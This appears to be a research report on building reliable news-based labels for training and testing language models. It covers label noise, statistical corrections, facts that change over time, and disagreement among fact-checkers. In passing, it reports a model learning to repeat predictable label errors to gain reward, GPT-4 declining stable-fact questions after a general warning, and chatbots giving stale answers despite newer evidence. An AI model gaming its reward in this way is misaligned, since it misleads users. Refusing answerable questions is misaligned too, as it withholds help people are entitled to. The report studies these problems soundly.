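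In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues trained a model with a verifier that accepted wrong sums if they were close to the right answer, and the model stopped improving too early. The results were worse when the verifier accepted these errors in only one direction (only sums that were too high, or only sums that were too low), even though it accepted fewer wrong answers. If a newspaper's errors tend to be in one direction, as Haslam and colleagues found in The New York Times's COVID-19 corrections, its average error rate will therefore understate the risk.

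Almost all this evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Results from Qwen models can also be misleading. One Qwen model gained 21.4 points on a maths test when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 when trained with correct ones. It may have seen the test before, since it could complete more than half of the problems from memory when given the first 60% of each.

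### Predicting what the press would print

Training against a news archive rewards a model for matching the archive, even where the archive is wrong. As long as the errors are unpredictable, the true answer still has the highest expected reward, since it matches the label 97% of the time. But if the model can predict an error, it gets a higher reward by repeating the error. Suppose local papers take the size of a plant's workforce from the owner's press releases, which count contractors as part of the workforce. A model trained on their stories would get a higher reward for giving the inflated figure, even if its pretraining data included the payroll records. With enough training of this kind, the model would in effect predict what a newspaper would print.

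Rewards for well-calibrated confidence, like the one Chandak and colleagues used, have the same weakness. They train a model to predict how often the press reports that something happened, which differs slightly from how often it happens.

Krestnikov's experiments offer some support for this. In larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, the correct solution's share of the probability was five points above an even split when the wrong answer was unpredictable, and seven points below when the model could learn which wrong answer would appear. Even then, the correct answer remained more probable than the wrong one. The experiments used arithmetic, so extending the result to news is speculative.

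### Checking the labels and correcting the score

A developer can start by re-checking a random sample of labels against original records, not other news stories. If 15 labels in a sample of 500 are wrong, the estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8% to 4.9%. For Model X, the formula gives an accuracy of 99%, but the true figure could be between 97.8% and 100%. To estimate the error rate to within half a percentage point, the developer would have to check about 4,500 labels.

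The formula is a special case of the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a 1978 method for working out how common something is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the general version:

**a = (A + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)**

Here q₁ is the share of right answers that the test marks right, and q₀ is the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong. If both equal 1 − e, the result is the formula above. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for scores given by model verifiers, with q₀ and q₁ estimated from a sample that people have checked.

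The denominator is again J. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small, and that a developer can reuse the same q₀ and q₁ for several models only if the verifier treats them all alike. It does not treat Models X and Y alike. The test marks all of Model Y's right answers right but only one in seven of its wrong answers wrong. Model Y's J is therefore 1/7, and dividing by it makes any error in the measured agreement rate seven times as large.

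Prediction-powered inference avoids this by comparing each model's answers directly with the re-checked sample:

**a = accuracy in the sample + λ(A − agreement rate in the sample)**

The developer chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose that Model Y gives the right answer on 482 of the 500 sampled items and matches the label on 497. Its accuracy in the sample is 96.4%, and it agrees with the labels on 99.4% of the sample and 99.5% of the whole test. With λ set to 1, the estimated accuracy is 96.4 + 99.5 − 99.4, or 96.5%, plus or minus about 1.5 points. The method works even though the model shares the archive's errors.

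Neither method repairs any labels. The developer can repair them efficiently by re-checking every claim on which a model disagrees with the label. For Model X, this means re-checking 394 of the 10,000 claims, which would find 297 of the 300 wrong labels. With those corrected, Model X would score 99.0% and Model Y 96.5%, which ranks them correctly.

The same check on Model Y alone would cover 50 claims and find no wrong labels, because Model Y agrees with every wrong label. The developer therefore needs to check the claims on which at least one of several models with different training data disagrees with the label, as well as a random sample of the claims on which they all agree with it. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used several models to find labels to review in a collection of fact-checking tests. People reviewed the 40% of examples on which at least one model's verdict differed from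 the original label, then corrected the wrong labels and moved the ambiguous examples to a separate set.

Northcutt and colleagues showed that a program searching for wrong labels can miss many of them. Their program flagged about a tenth of the ImageNet images, which led to an estimated error rate of 6%. But when experts examined a sample of the unflagged images, they judged 16% of those labels wrong, which raised the estimate to around 20%.

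OpenAI's SimpleQA test includes only questions to which two people independently gave the same answer (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, 2024). To check the test, OpenAI had a third person answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and the grading program marked 56 of the answers wrong. Of these, 15 were grading mistakes and 13 were the third person's own errors. The other 28 came from problems with the questions or labels, an error rate of about 3%. Some questions were ambiguous, and on others reputable sources disagreed, as with the date on which Richard Nixon retired from the naval reserve.

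That estimate may be too low. Wikipedia was a source for about four-fifths of the questions, and a third person who consults the same page as the first two will repeat its mistakes.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cleaned up the same test more strictly. They used several models with web search to look for conflicting sources, then removed or corrected the affected questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose at each step:

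| Stage | Questions left | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the check for conflicting sources | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| After removing ambiguous or conflicting items without numbers | 1,117 | 56.1% |
| After removing numerical items whose sources differed by more than 5% | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| After accepting a range of answers to numerical questions | 1,073 | 58.4% |

Haas and colleagues discarded 12% of the questions at these stages, four times the error rate that Wei and colleagues had estimated. Some of those questions were merely ambiguous, but an earlier step probably also raised the figure. When choosing between similar questions, Haas and colleagues had preferred those that leading models got wrong. If a question's label is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, which makes the question look difficult. A developer who wants a hard test should therefore check the labels after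 selecting the hardest questions, not before.

For training, a statistical correction is less useful. Zhu and Kang tried five modified training methods on data with half the labels wrong. One was designed for noisy rewards, and they gave it the true error rate. All five left the model 3.1 to 7.3 points behind one trained on clean labels. Egashira and colleagues had more success by mixing in a reliable verifier. Using it at every tenth step undid most of the damage when training had stalled, but they had to use it at every second step to prevent a collapse. Correcting the labels beforehand is likely to be cheaper, since each corrected label can be reused in every later training run.

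In their clean-up, Haas and colleagues dropped 809 questions, 30% of those remaining at that stage, because the questions depended on websites that restrict AI companies' use of their pages. A developer with licences from those publishers could have kept the questions.

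## How should facts that change be labelled?

Re-checking a label against original records shows whether it was right at the time. A news label can also go wrong later, either because the world changes or because reporters learn more about what happened. In both cases a newer article contradicts the label, but the labeller needs to treat the two cases differently.

### Three dates

The label for a fact that changes depends on when the fact held, when the article appeared, and when someone asked the model. Suppose the Halvern story's figure of 340 employees came from the plant owner's count in December 2025. The agency published the story in March 2026. In September the plant lays off 100 people, and in October a user asks a chatbot how many people work there. The right answer is now 240, but 340 was true in December and may still have been true in March.

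The label's as-of date should be December 2025. A labeller who uses the publication date assumes that the number didn't change between December and publication. If the question includes the date ("How many people did the plant employ in December 2025?"), the label stays correct even if the number later changes.

Adding a date doesn't help if the figure was wrong even for that date. Most people killed by an earthquake die on the first day, but the count rises for weeks as rescuers find bodies. An early count therefore understates how many people had died, although it was the best answer available that day. The labeller can avoid the problem by asking how many deaths officials had reported by a given hour, because later discoveries don't change that answer.

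### The death toll in Myanmar

On 28 March 2025, a magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck near Mandalay, Myanmar. *Myanmar Reports Over 140 Dead After Magnitude 7.7 Earthquake* (Tomas, 2025) gave the first official death toll the next morning. Later that day, Saksornchai (2025) reported that the toll had risen from 1,002 to 1,644 within a few hours. On 31 March, Fortune (2025) put it at more than 1,700, and Smithsonian Magazine at more than 2,000.

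The table shows how a careful labeller would have judged two statements at each point.

| Time of report | Official count | "The government has reported over 1,500 deaths in Myanmar" | "The earthquake killed over 1,500 people in Myanmar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March, morning | Over 140 | False | Not established |
| 29 March, later | 1,002 | False | Not established |
| 29 March, hours after that | 1,644 | True | True |
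| 31 March | Over 1,700, then over 2,000 | True | True |

The statement in the last column was almost certainly true all along. A labeller who marked it false on the first morning, because officials had counted only 140 bodies, would have penalised models for a correct answer.

A calendar date is too coarse for a story like this, since officials gave three counts on 29 March alone. A date can also be ambiguous if the time zone isn't given. Saksornchai's article is timestamped 6:54 p.m. on 29 March in New York, when it was already the morning of 30 March in Myanmar.

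Later counts continued to differ. The Pacific Disaster Center's *M7.7 Myanmar Earthquake* (2025) gives more than 3,800 reported deaths. The military government counted 3,770, but only in areas it controlled, while two Burmese news organisations, the Democratic Voice of Burma and Mizzima, counted 4,549 and 5,352. A test question therefore has to specify whose count to use, and whether to include the roughly 100 people who died in Thailand.

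### An estimate that chatbots mistook for a count

The US Geological Survey (USGS) published estimates from its PAGER system. Immediately after an earthquake, PAGER estimates the likely deaths and economic losses, which the USGS says helps governments and aid organisations decide how to respond. On 28 March, Malay Mail (2025) reported that the USGS estimated a 35% chance of between 1,000 and 10,000 deaths. About 12 hours after the earthquake, a revised estimate gave a 35% chance of 10,000 to 100,000 deaths and a 36% chance of more than 100,000.

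Some news reports misstated the revision. The headline of The Asia Business Daily's *Shallow Epicenter Raises 35% Probability of Over 100,000 Deaths* gives the probability for one range of deaths as that of the other, although the article matches them correctly. Risingbd's *Death toll may surpass 10000 in Myanmar quake* (2025) begins by saying that the toll "is expected to exceed 10,000", without giving the odds. It also quotes Susan Hough, a USGS scientist, who says such tolls are hard to predict, partly because they depend on the time of day.

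A labeller can safely record that early on 29 March the USGS put the chance of more than 10,000 deaths at 71%, because that statement stays true whatever the final toll. The lower counts that followed don't show the estimate was wrong, since it left a 29% chance of 10,000 deaths or fewer.

When European broadcasters asked four assistants about the death toll two months later, several answers mentioned the estimate. According to the EBU, Perplexity's answer to the Italian broadcaster Rai said the figures "have not been officially confirmed", as if they were a count that had yet to be confirmed. Gemini's answer to RTVE, the Spanish broadcaster, said the USGS had initially estimated that the toll could exceed 10,000, but did not say how likely this was.

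RTVE suggested saying that the USGS model gave a 35% probability of between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths. That wording is clearer, but it omits the 36% probability of more than 100,000 deaths. It also omits the time of the estimate, which matters because the earlier estimate gave the same 35% probability for between 1,000 and 10,000 deaths.

### What revision histories reveal

Researchers can measure how news changes by comparing saved versions of the same article. *NewsEdits* (Spangher, Ren and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.6 million versions of 1.2 million articles, published from 2006 to 2021 by 22 English- and French-language outlets. Between versions, newsrooms edited 17.6% of sentences, added 6.8% and deleted 3.6%. At outlets known for breaking news, such as the AP, the median time to an update was under two hours.

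Many of these edits only changed the wording. A program found events in 43.5% of a sample of edited sentences, and in 37.1% of those the event differed between versions. Multiplying these two figures by the 17.6% suggests that about 2.8% of sentences report a different event in the next version. This estimate is rough because the program counted "meeting" becoming "talks" as a changed event, along with real developments such as "injured" becoming "died". It could also miss a death toll that rose from 1,002 to 1,644 if the verb stayed the same.

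*NewsEdits 2.0* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2024) separates factual updates from changes of style and narrative, such as added background. Journalists labelled 9,200 pairs of sentences, and a model trained on their labels then classified a much larger collection, marking 8.9% of about 1.16 million edited sentences as factual updates. The paper's breakdown by subject gives lower shares, from 1.6% for business to 5.9% for politics and 6.4% for disasters. The figures don't fully agree, and the model often misclassified factual edits, but factual updates are a small minority of edits in all of them.

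About three-quarters of the factual updates were new sentences. A new sentence can make an old one out of date without changing it, so a labeller has to check the label against the whole of the latest version.

Revision histories also stop when a newsroom stops updating the page. After the layoffs at the Halvern plant, the agency would write a new story and leave the March story unchanged. In the EBU's test, Copilot cited a 2006 BBC article for the statement that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford". The article may have been accurate when it appeared, in which case the BBC had nothing to correct.

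### Can a model predict which facts will change?

A developer with millions of labels can't keep re-checking them all, so it would help to know which are likely to change. Spangher and colleagues tested whether models could read the old version of an article and predict which sentences would receive a factual update. They also gave the task to a former journalist, who saw each sentence without the rest of the article.

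| Predictor | F1 for sentences with a factual update | Correct on all sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with the full article | 15.4% | 84.9% |
| Fine-tuned model, with the full article | 25.4% | 86.4% |
| Journalist, with the sentence only | 41.2% | 69.2% |

GPT-4 had higher overall accuracy than the journalist only because most sentences had no factual update, so the F1 score is the better measure here.

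Some types of sentence were much more likely to change. In a sample of 100, half of the sentences with a factual update described a recent event and 28% contained a statistic, compared with 8% of the other sentences in each case. None of the updated sentences described a historical event. Sentences that the model rated most likely to change included "There are no immediate reports of casualties" and "His trial has not yet started."

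When Spangher and colleagues considered only the sentences that their model rated very likely to change, its precision rose to 74%. A developer could use such predictions to decide which labels to re-check first, but not to certify the rest as permanent. Current models may do better than GPT-4, but updates still depend partly on chance, including whether an editor bothers to revise a minor detail.

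### Four rules and their costs

One rule is to judge an answer by what was known on the day the model gave it. The EBU's journalists marked "Pope Francis" wrong in May 2025 because Leo XIV had already succeeded him. Suzgun and colleagues kept the answers and the evidence close in date by asking chatbots about that day's BBC articles. This rule avoids penalising a chatbot for missing later developments, but the tester has to save the evidence available at the time. It is also hard to repeat the test with a newer model, because web search would find later reporting. Under this rule, a death toll that soon proves too low still gets full marks.

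Another rule is to refresh the labels every month. Suppose that 2% of the answers change each month. With monthly checks, about 1% of the labels would be out of date on average. Without checks, the share would reach 3% after six weeks, about the same as the estimated error rate of local newspapers, and 21% after a year. Re-checking takes labour, and it makes results somewhat harder to compare, since models tested in different months are scored against different answers. Testers can make comparison easier by running some older models again after each refresh. Monthly checks are still far too slow for a death toll in its first week.

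A developer can instead give each label an expiry date. If a fact has probability h of changing in each period, and the developer accepts a probability s that the label is out of date, the label should expire after

**T = ln(1 − s)/ln(1 − h)**

periods. The table uses s = 3% and rough guesses for h.

| Fact | Assumed chance of change | Expires after |
|---|---|---|
| Official death toll in the first days | 50% a day | 1 hour |
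| Number of employees at a plant | 5% a month | 18 days |
| Head of government | 20% a year | 7 weeks |
| Official language | 0.1% a year | 30 years |

However, 97% of the labels are still right when they expire, and the developer must either discard them or pay someone to check them again. The guesses for h may also be poor, given how badly models predicted factual updates. Some facts have a better expiry date of their own. For example, the Halvern council's plan to choose a supplier in June 2026 expires when the council chooses or at the end of that month, whichever comes first.

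The last rule is to wait before accepting a label. Waiting one day would catch many of The New York Times's corrections, but it would help little with the Myanmar death toll. The count at the end of 29 March was less than half of the government's later figure, and after three days it was still only a little over half. A correction notice would not have alerted the labeller either, because "over 140" was an accurate report of what officials had said. Waiting several weeks would work better, but the test could no longer measure how chatbots handle breaking news, and a new model might already have learned the answer in training.

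Waiting before labelling a fact is best for finished events, such as earthquakes and elections, because the evidence about them improves. For continuing states, such as the size of a workforce, waiting only makes the label older, so giving the label an expiry date works better.

### Why old articles teach stale answers

A developer can refresh a test of a few thousand questions, but a training set made from decades of news is much harder to keep current. The archive contains many present-tense statements that were true when written and are false now.

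For example, Francis was pope from March 2013 to April 2025, and Leo XIV succeeded him in May 2025. Suppose a developer takes one label for the question "Who is the pope?" from each month of an archive covering March 2013 to November 2026, which gives 146 labels for Francis and 19 for Leo. Nearly all were right when the articles appeared, but when used as rewards for an undated question, they favour the outdated answer by more than seven to one. The average advantage of being right, which was 0.94 with 3% random errors, falls to −0.77, so training would push the model towards "Francis".

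Pretraining on the same articles is less risky, because the surrounding text often shows when the reporter was writing. Turning a sentence into an undated question removes that information. The developer can restore it by adding a date, for example by asking who was pope in a particular month, which makes nearly all the labels correct again.

But users rarely include a date in their questions. To answer these questions, the model needs today's date in its input and some idea of how old its knowledge is. The developer could also keep only the newest label for each undated question, although that label may go out of date after the model's release. For facts that change often, rewarding the model for searching or for including a date in its answer is probably better.

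### When a chatbot has an old document, or ignores a new one

Models that can search still sometimes give outdated answers. The EBU lists outdated information among the most common accuracy problems in its 2025 test. Copilot named Francis as the current pope in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Gemini described Donald Trump's re-election as a possibility in May 2025, although the White House page it cited had the correct information. In these cases the models probably relied on what they had learned in training despite newer evidence. In other cases the search results were old. When asked what NATO does, for example, Copilot cited an article from 2014 and a video from 2022. The EBU doesn't report how often each problem occurred.

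The test by Suzgun and colleagues showed that the best chatbots now find new facts easily. But its questions came from recent articles, so it was a weaker test of whether chatbots notice when a page they find is old.

Spangher and colleagues tested this ability by giving GPT-4 a sentence from an outdated article and a question. In one example, the sentence described a lockdown that had since ended, and the question was whether someone could visit the White House "right now". GPT-4 was supposed to decline to answer if the sentence didn't contain the answer or the answer was out of date. The table shows how often it declined three types of question when given different information about whether the sentence might be outdated.

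| Information given to GPT-4 | Answer should not change | Answer might change | Answer likely to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| General warning | 30.0% | 87.1% | 98.8% |
| Predicted chance of an update | 10.6% | 74.1% | 95.9% |
| Whether the facts had in fact changed | 12.4% | 75.9% | 94.1% |

Without a warning, GPT-4 always answered. A general warning made it too cautious, and it declined 30% of the questions about stable facts. The predictions reduced that share to about 11%, even though the model that made them was often wrong.

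The three types of question are less distinct than they sound. When GPT-4 answered every question, its score was the share that it was right to answer rather than decline. That share was 8.8% for questions whose answers "might" change but 38.8% for those whose answers were "likely" to, the reverse of what one would expect. GPT-4 also wrote the questions and judged the answers, so some of the results may reflect its mistakes.

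The assistants in the EBU's test were rarely so cautious, declining 17 of 3,113 questions. But a chatbot can answer without misleading people if it dates the fact. If it tells a user in October 2026 that the Eastgate plant employed 340 people in December 2025, the statement is true and the user can see that it may be out of date. If it says the plant employs 340 people, the statement is false. A verifier that compares only the number with the label would give both answers the same reward.

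## What can journalism settle when a claim is disputed or second-hand?

Adding a date to a label keeps it true only if the article stated the fact itself, and much of the news reports what other people have said. If an article reports a minister's claim that unemployment has fallen, it supports the label "the minister said that unemployment had fallen" but doesn't establish whether it fell. If the article also gives the official figures, a labeller can make a second label from those.

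### Who vouches for the claim?

The same rule applies to anonymous sources, allegations, predictions and expert quotations.

| Kind of statement | Label that the article supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous source | Adweek reported, citing two unnamed people, that Anthropic had a deal with the AP. | Whether the deal exists |
| Allegation | CNN accused Perplexity of copyright infringement in May 2026. | Whether Perplexity infringed CNN's copyright |
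| Prediction | Halvern's mayor said in March 2026 that closing the Eastgate plant would cut the city's emissions by a third. | Whether emissions will fall by that much |
| Expert quotation | Nick Diakopoulos saw OpenAI's deal with the AP partly as a hedge against losing in court. | Whether that was OpenAI's motive |

Later reporting can settle some of these claims. A court may rule on the allegation, and one of the companies may confirm the deal. A second outlet that cites unnamed people adds less, because they may be the same two people. The mayor's prediction can't be checked until the plant closes, and even then someone must estimate what emissions would have been if it had stayed open. An expert's remark is better evidence when it describes a published finding, but then the labeller should use the publication itself.

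A label that says who made a claim can be true even if the speaker was wrong, but it is false if the reporter misstated what the speaker said. People quoted in American newspapers reported misquotations in 21% of stories, and researchers make similar mistakes. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) compared verdicts from two American fact-checking sites, Snopes and PolitiFact, and found that they differed on 228 of 749 matching claims, or 30.4%. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) repeats the count but gives the percentage as 6.5%, which is the share of the sites' claims that matched. The label "Lee and colleagues found that 6.5% of matching verdicts differed" would be false even though it names its source.

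### Five causes of dispute

More reporting can often settle a dispute that exists only because evidence is missing. On 9 April 2021, for example, Snopes examined a claim that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack and rated it "Unproven". Three days later, PolitiFact rated it false.

A claim can also be hard to settle because its wording is vague. Wilde and colleagues give the example of a claim that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. The UN has 193 members, so "most" means at least 97, and a reporter could in principle count the states that have said this. But the count would depend on what qualifies as "openly" and "serious". The labeller should define these words or drop the claim.

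People can also agree on the facts but apply different thresholds. Donald Trump said he had won awards for environmental protection, and he had received one for donating land in New York State. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) reports that PolitiFact rated the statement half true, while The Washington Post's Fact Checker gave it four Pinocchios, its rating for "whoppers". Further reporting about the award probably wouldn't make these ratings agree, but a written rule about exaggeration might.

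When evidence conflicts, reporting helps if it explains why. Myanmar's military government counted fewer earthquake deaths than two Burmese news organisations did, but it counted only in areas it controlled. Shared evidence doesn't always produce agreement, however. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025) describes an exercise in which five experts judged the same five medical claims from the same research abstracts, and their agreement remained low even after several rounds of changes to the instructions. The paper warns against generalising from so few claims.

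Finally, some disputes are about values. Reporters can establish how many jobs the Eastgate plant provides and how much carbon it emits, but not whether the council was right to close it. For that question, the only safe label is a record of who supports the closure and who opposes it.

### How often do fact-checkers agree?

Fact-checkers try to judge disputed claims instead of just reporting them. *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (Uscinski and Butler, 2013) objected to some of their methods, including giving one rating to a statement that contains several facts and rating predictions before the event. *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (Amazeen, 2015) replied that the 2013 paper's sample included organisations that did not check facts regularly or consistently. It also treated agreement between fact-checkers as a sign of accuracy. *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still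 Naïve)* (Uscinski, 2015) answered that shared political bias could explain the agreement just as easily.

A labeller can deal with the two objections about method by splitting statements into atomic claims and excluding predictions. Uscinski's point about agreement is harder to answer, partly because fact-checkers read one another's work. PolitiFact's article about DMX, for example, cited the one by Snopes.

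Findings also differ on how much fact-checkers agree. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* gives figures for television adverts, apparently from Amazeen's research. Lim's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018) examines statements by presidential candidates. Altuncu and colleagues summarise Lim's counts and a 2023 study by Lelo of five Brazilian organisations.

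| Study | Fact-checkers and material | Claims checked by more than one | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Press Institute | FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and the Post on adverts, 2008 and 2012 | 150 | 95–100% |
| Lim | PolitiFact and the Post on candidates, 2013–2016 | 77 | 64% gave the same rating |
| Lee and colleagues | Snopes and PolitiFact, 2016–2022 | 749 | 70% gave the same rating |
| Lelo | Five Brazilian organisations, 2022 election | 142 | 68% |
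| Markowitz and colleagues | PolitiFact and the Post on Trump as president | 397 | Severity ratings had a correlation of 0.45 |

Much of the difference comes from how researchers treat degrees of inaccuracy. Amazeen counted all of them as the same, which makes agreement easier to reach (Poynter, 2017). A draft of Lim's study instead split a five-point scale in two and reported that 14 of 70 claims had received "completely opposite ratings". But most of the variation was in the middle of the scale, where the split turned neighbouring ratings into opposites. One fact-checker never called a claim entirely true when the other called it entirely false.

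In the published version, Lim found that the two fact-checkers agreed fairly often on obvious truths and outright falsehoods but much less often on statements rated "Half True" or "Mostly False". Markowitz and colleagues found the same pattern. The Post's ratings were nearly unanimous for statements that PolitiFact had rated "Pants on Fire", its worst rating, but seemed almost random for those it had rated half-true.

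Lee and colleagues emphasise that only one of their 749 pairs was a real contradiction. Ben Carson, a Republican politician, had written that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should lose their citizenship. Snopes took this to mean immigrants, while PolitiFact thought it could mean any American. Lee and colleagues explained the other 227 differences as follows:

- Snopes had a more detailed set of ratings (98 pairs).
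- The fact-checkers focused on different parts of the claim (59).
- The claims were similar but not the same (57).
- One fact-checker had published before the evidence was available (13).

These explanations are reasonable, but the differences can still cause problems for a labeller. For example, both sites found that members of Congress had not given themselves a 21% pay rise. Snopes rated the claim "False", but PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False" because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up. If a test used one site's exact rating as its label, a model could be marked wrong for agreeing with the other site.

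The near-total agreement on truth and falsehood that Markowitz and colleagues report is partly a result of how their data were selected. The Post's database contained only statements the newspaper had judged false or misleading, so any PolitiFact statement found there had already failed the Post's check. The researchers also searched the database for 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true, and found one. They searched for exact wording, so they could have missed others.

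Chance also inflates the agreement percentages, because fact-checkers mostly choose suspicious claims. PolitiFact rated 11% of claims true or mostly true, and Snopes rated 29% that way. If the two had assigned ratings at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed about two-thirds of the time on whether a claim was at least mostly true. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.52 in Lim's draft, according to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017).

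These studies suggest using fact-checkers' clearest verdicts as labels and treating the middle ratings with caution. A second fact-checker's verdict is rarely available. Altuncu and colleagues collected fact-checks from 39 organisations and found that only 2,977 of 113,762 distinct claims, or 2.6%, had been checked by more than one. Their program used strict criteria for matching claims, so the true share may be higher.

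The shortage of true claims is a bigger problem. *Fact-check?* (2026) reports that only 8% of the verdicts in the same collection were "true". A model that denied every claim would therefore look very accurate, as it would in NewsGuard's audits. Wisconsin Watch is an exception: 74% of its verdicts were "true", because it answers readers' questions with a yes or a no.

Fact-checkers agree less on broad political questions. Marietta, Barker and Bowser's *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics* compared how three fact-checkers treated climate change, racism and the national debt, and found substantial differences in both the questions they asked and the answers they gave. According to a summary by Lee and colleagues, the fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the debt, and only PolitiFact examined the influence of racism.

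### Four ways to label a disputed claim

Suppose Halvern's mayor says the Eastgate plant produces a third of the city's carbon emissions, while its owner says a fifth. One of them is right, and a careful labeller gives the mayor's figure a 60% chance of being correct. The table shows how three answers would score under different labelling schemes. The first scheme appears twice because its scores depend on how it treats ambiguity.

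| Scheme | "A third" | "A fifth" | "The mayor says a third, but the owner says a fifth" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false, with ambiguous claims counted as true | Right | Right | Right |
| True/false, with unsettled claims counted as false | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Four verdicts, including conflicting evidence | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Probability (expected penalty) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.24, if the model also gives the mayor's figure a 60% chance |
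| Record of who holds what | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

True/false labels are the simplest to score, but they do little to teach a model to express the right amount of doubt. If ambiguous claims are labeled true, the model can state either of two conflicting figures as fact without penalty. Labeling them false teaches it to avoid such claims or attribute them to a source, even when one side has much better evidence.

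The best-known four-verdict scheme comes from *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a collection of 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. The verdicts are "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". For each claim, one person wrote questions, answered them from web pages and gave a verdict. Another person then gave a verdict from the questions and answers alone. If the verdicts differed, new people repeated the process, and the researchers discarded the claim if the verdicts differed again.

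This procedure removes many unreliable labels, but it probably also removes some of the most disputed claims. Schlichtkrull and colleagues had already excluded predictions and personal opinions. When a new group relabelled 100 of the remaining claims, agreement was 0.62 on one version of kappa and 0.50 on another.

The fourth verdict also combines two problems. When sources conflict, a good answer gives both accounts, but when a claim is cherry-picked, it should add the missing context. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) uses the verdict for a claim that the United States had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. Emissions have fallen in some years and risen in others, so the sources needn't conflict. A model trained on this label would learn that something was wrong with the claim, but not whether to give both accounts or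 add context.

Probabilities can show which answer the evidence favours. The penalty in the table is the squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, a measure forecasting researchers also use. If the mayor's figure has a 60% chance of being right, the model's expected penalty is lowest when its confidence is 60%. But a developer can calculate the penalty only once someone has established the answer. If no one ever does, the 60% is just the labeller's opinion, and training teaches the model to copy that opinion.

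A record of who claims what avoids this problem, since it is accurate whichever figure is right. But it can teach false balance. Russia had shelled the monastery in NPR's test, yet if the record listed both governments' accounts, an answer that left open who shelled it would get full marks. This approach therefore works best for disputes that the evidence doesn't settle.

Some fact-checkers already avoid fixed categories. *Show Me the Work* (2025) notes that Full Fact and the Italian site Pagella Politica publish verdicts of a sentence or more, which can specify which parts of a claim are true. One fact-checker interviewed for that study warned that these verdicts can contain loaded language. A developer would have to split such a verdict into atomic claims before scoring a model against it.

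### Should ambiguous claims count as true?

NewsBench's experts marked a claim false only if the evidence clearly contradicted it, so they counted ambiguous or legitimately disputed claims as true. This rule sensibly stops a test from penalising a model for taking one side of a question that experts haven't settled.

But in the Halvern example, the rule would count both "a third" and "a fifth" as true, although they can't both be right. A model could give different figures to different users and still have a false-claim rate of zero. NewsBench's separate neutrality score might catch a one-sided answer on a political question, but it would be less useful for a dispute about a number. The rule also hides smaller flaws, like those the senior fact-checker later found in claims the experts had marked true.

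PolitiFact's journalists instead ask whether the speaker has proved the claim, according to the American Press Institute. Under that standard, an unsupported claim would get a lower rating even if nobody had refuted it. This is useful for judging politicians, who can reasonably be expected to have evidence for what they say, but it could penalise a chatbot for a true statement that is hard to document.

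Reporting disputed claims stated as fact separately, as a third category, would let readers see whether a model's good score depends on the NewsBench rule. Suppose 1% of a model's claims are clearly false and another 3% are disputed but stated as fact. Its false-claim rate is 1% under the NewsBench rule, but 4% if disputed claims count as false. In training, the developer could reward the model for attributing the disputed claims to their sources.

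### When a model's sources contradict one another

Models with web search often find sources that disagree. Such sources contributed to a third of the errors in the BBC test by Suzgun and colleagues, but that test could not give a chatbot credit for reporting the disagreement.

AVeriTeC includes a verdict for claims with conflicting or cherry-picked evidence, but early models did poorly on it. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues gave their own system the correct evidence, it had an F1 of 0.74 for refuted claims but only 0.15 for conflicting or cherry-picked ones. The system chose this verdict whenever some evidence seemed to support a claim and some seemed to refute it, and was right only 10% of the time. Often it had mistaken background information for a contradiction. GPT-3.5, working without search, had an F1 of 0.02 for conflicting or cherry-picked claims.

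Those models are long out of date, and overall accuracy doesn't show whether newer ones handle conflicting evidence better. On AVeriTeC's development set, *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists accuracies of 53.2% for GPT-4o without evidence and 75.2% for HerO, a system built on Llama 3.1. A program that answered "refuted" every time would score 61.0%. A system that never recognised conflicting evidence or cherry-picking could still score as much as 92.4%, because only 7.6% of the claims have that label.

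*ConflictRAG* (2026) aims to detect and resolve contradictions in retrieved text, while *ConflictScore* (2026) measures how models handle them in their answers. In one *ConflictScore* task, a model writes a short report from a set of documents. A second version of the prompt also tells it to hedge and acknowledge different viewpoints. Comparing the two can show whether a model reports conflict only when told to. A third prompt makes the model choose between answers A and B, so it can't report a conflict.

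The labels in such tests need checking too. In *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), language models annotated the documents and judged the answers, and people reviewed samples of both. If the annotating model and the model under test misread a conflict in the same way, the error will not show up in the score.

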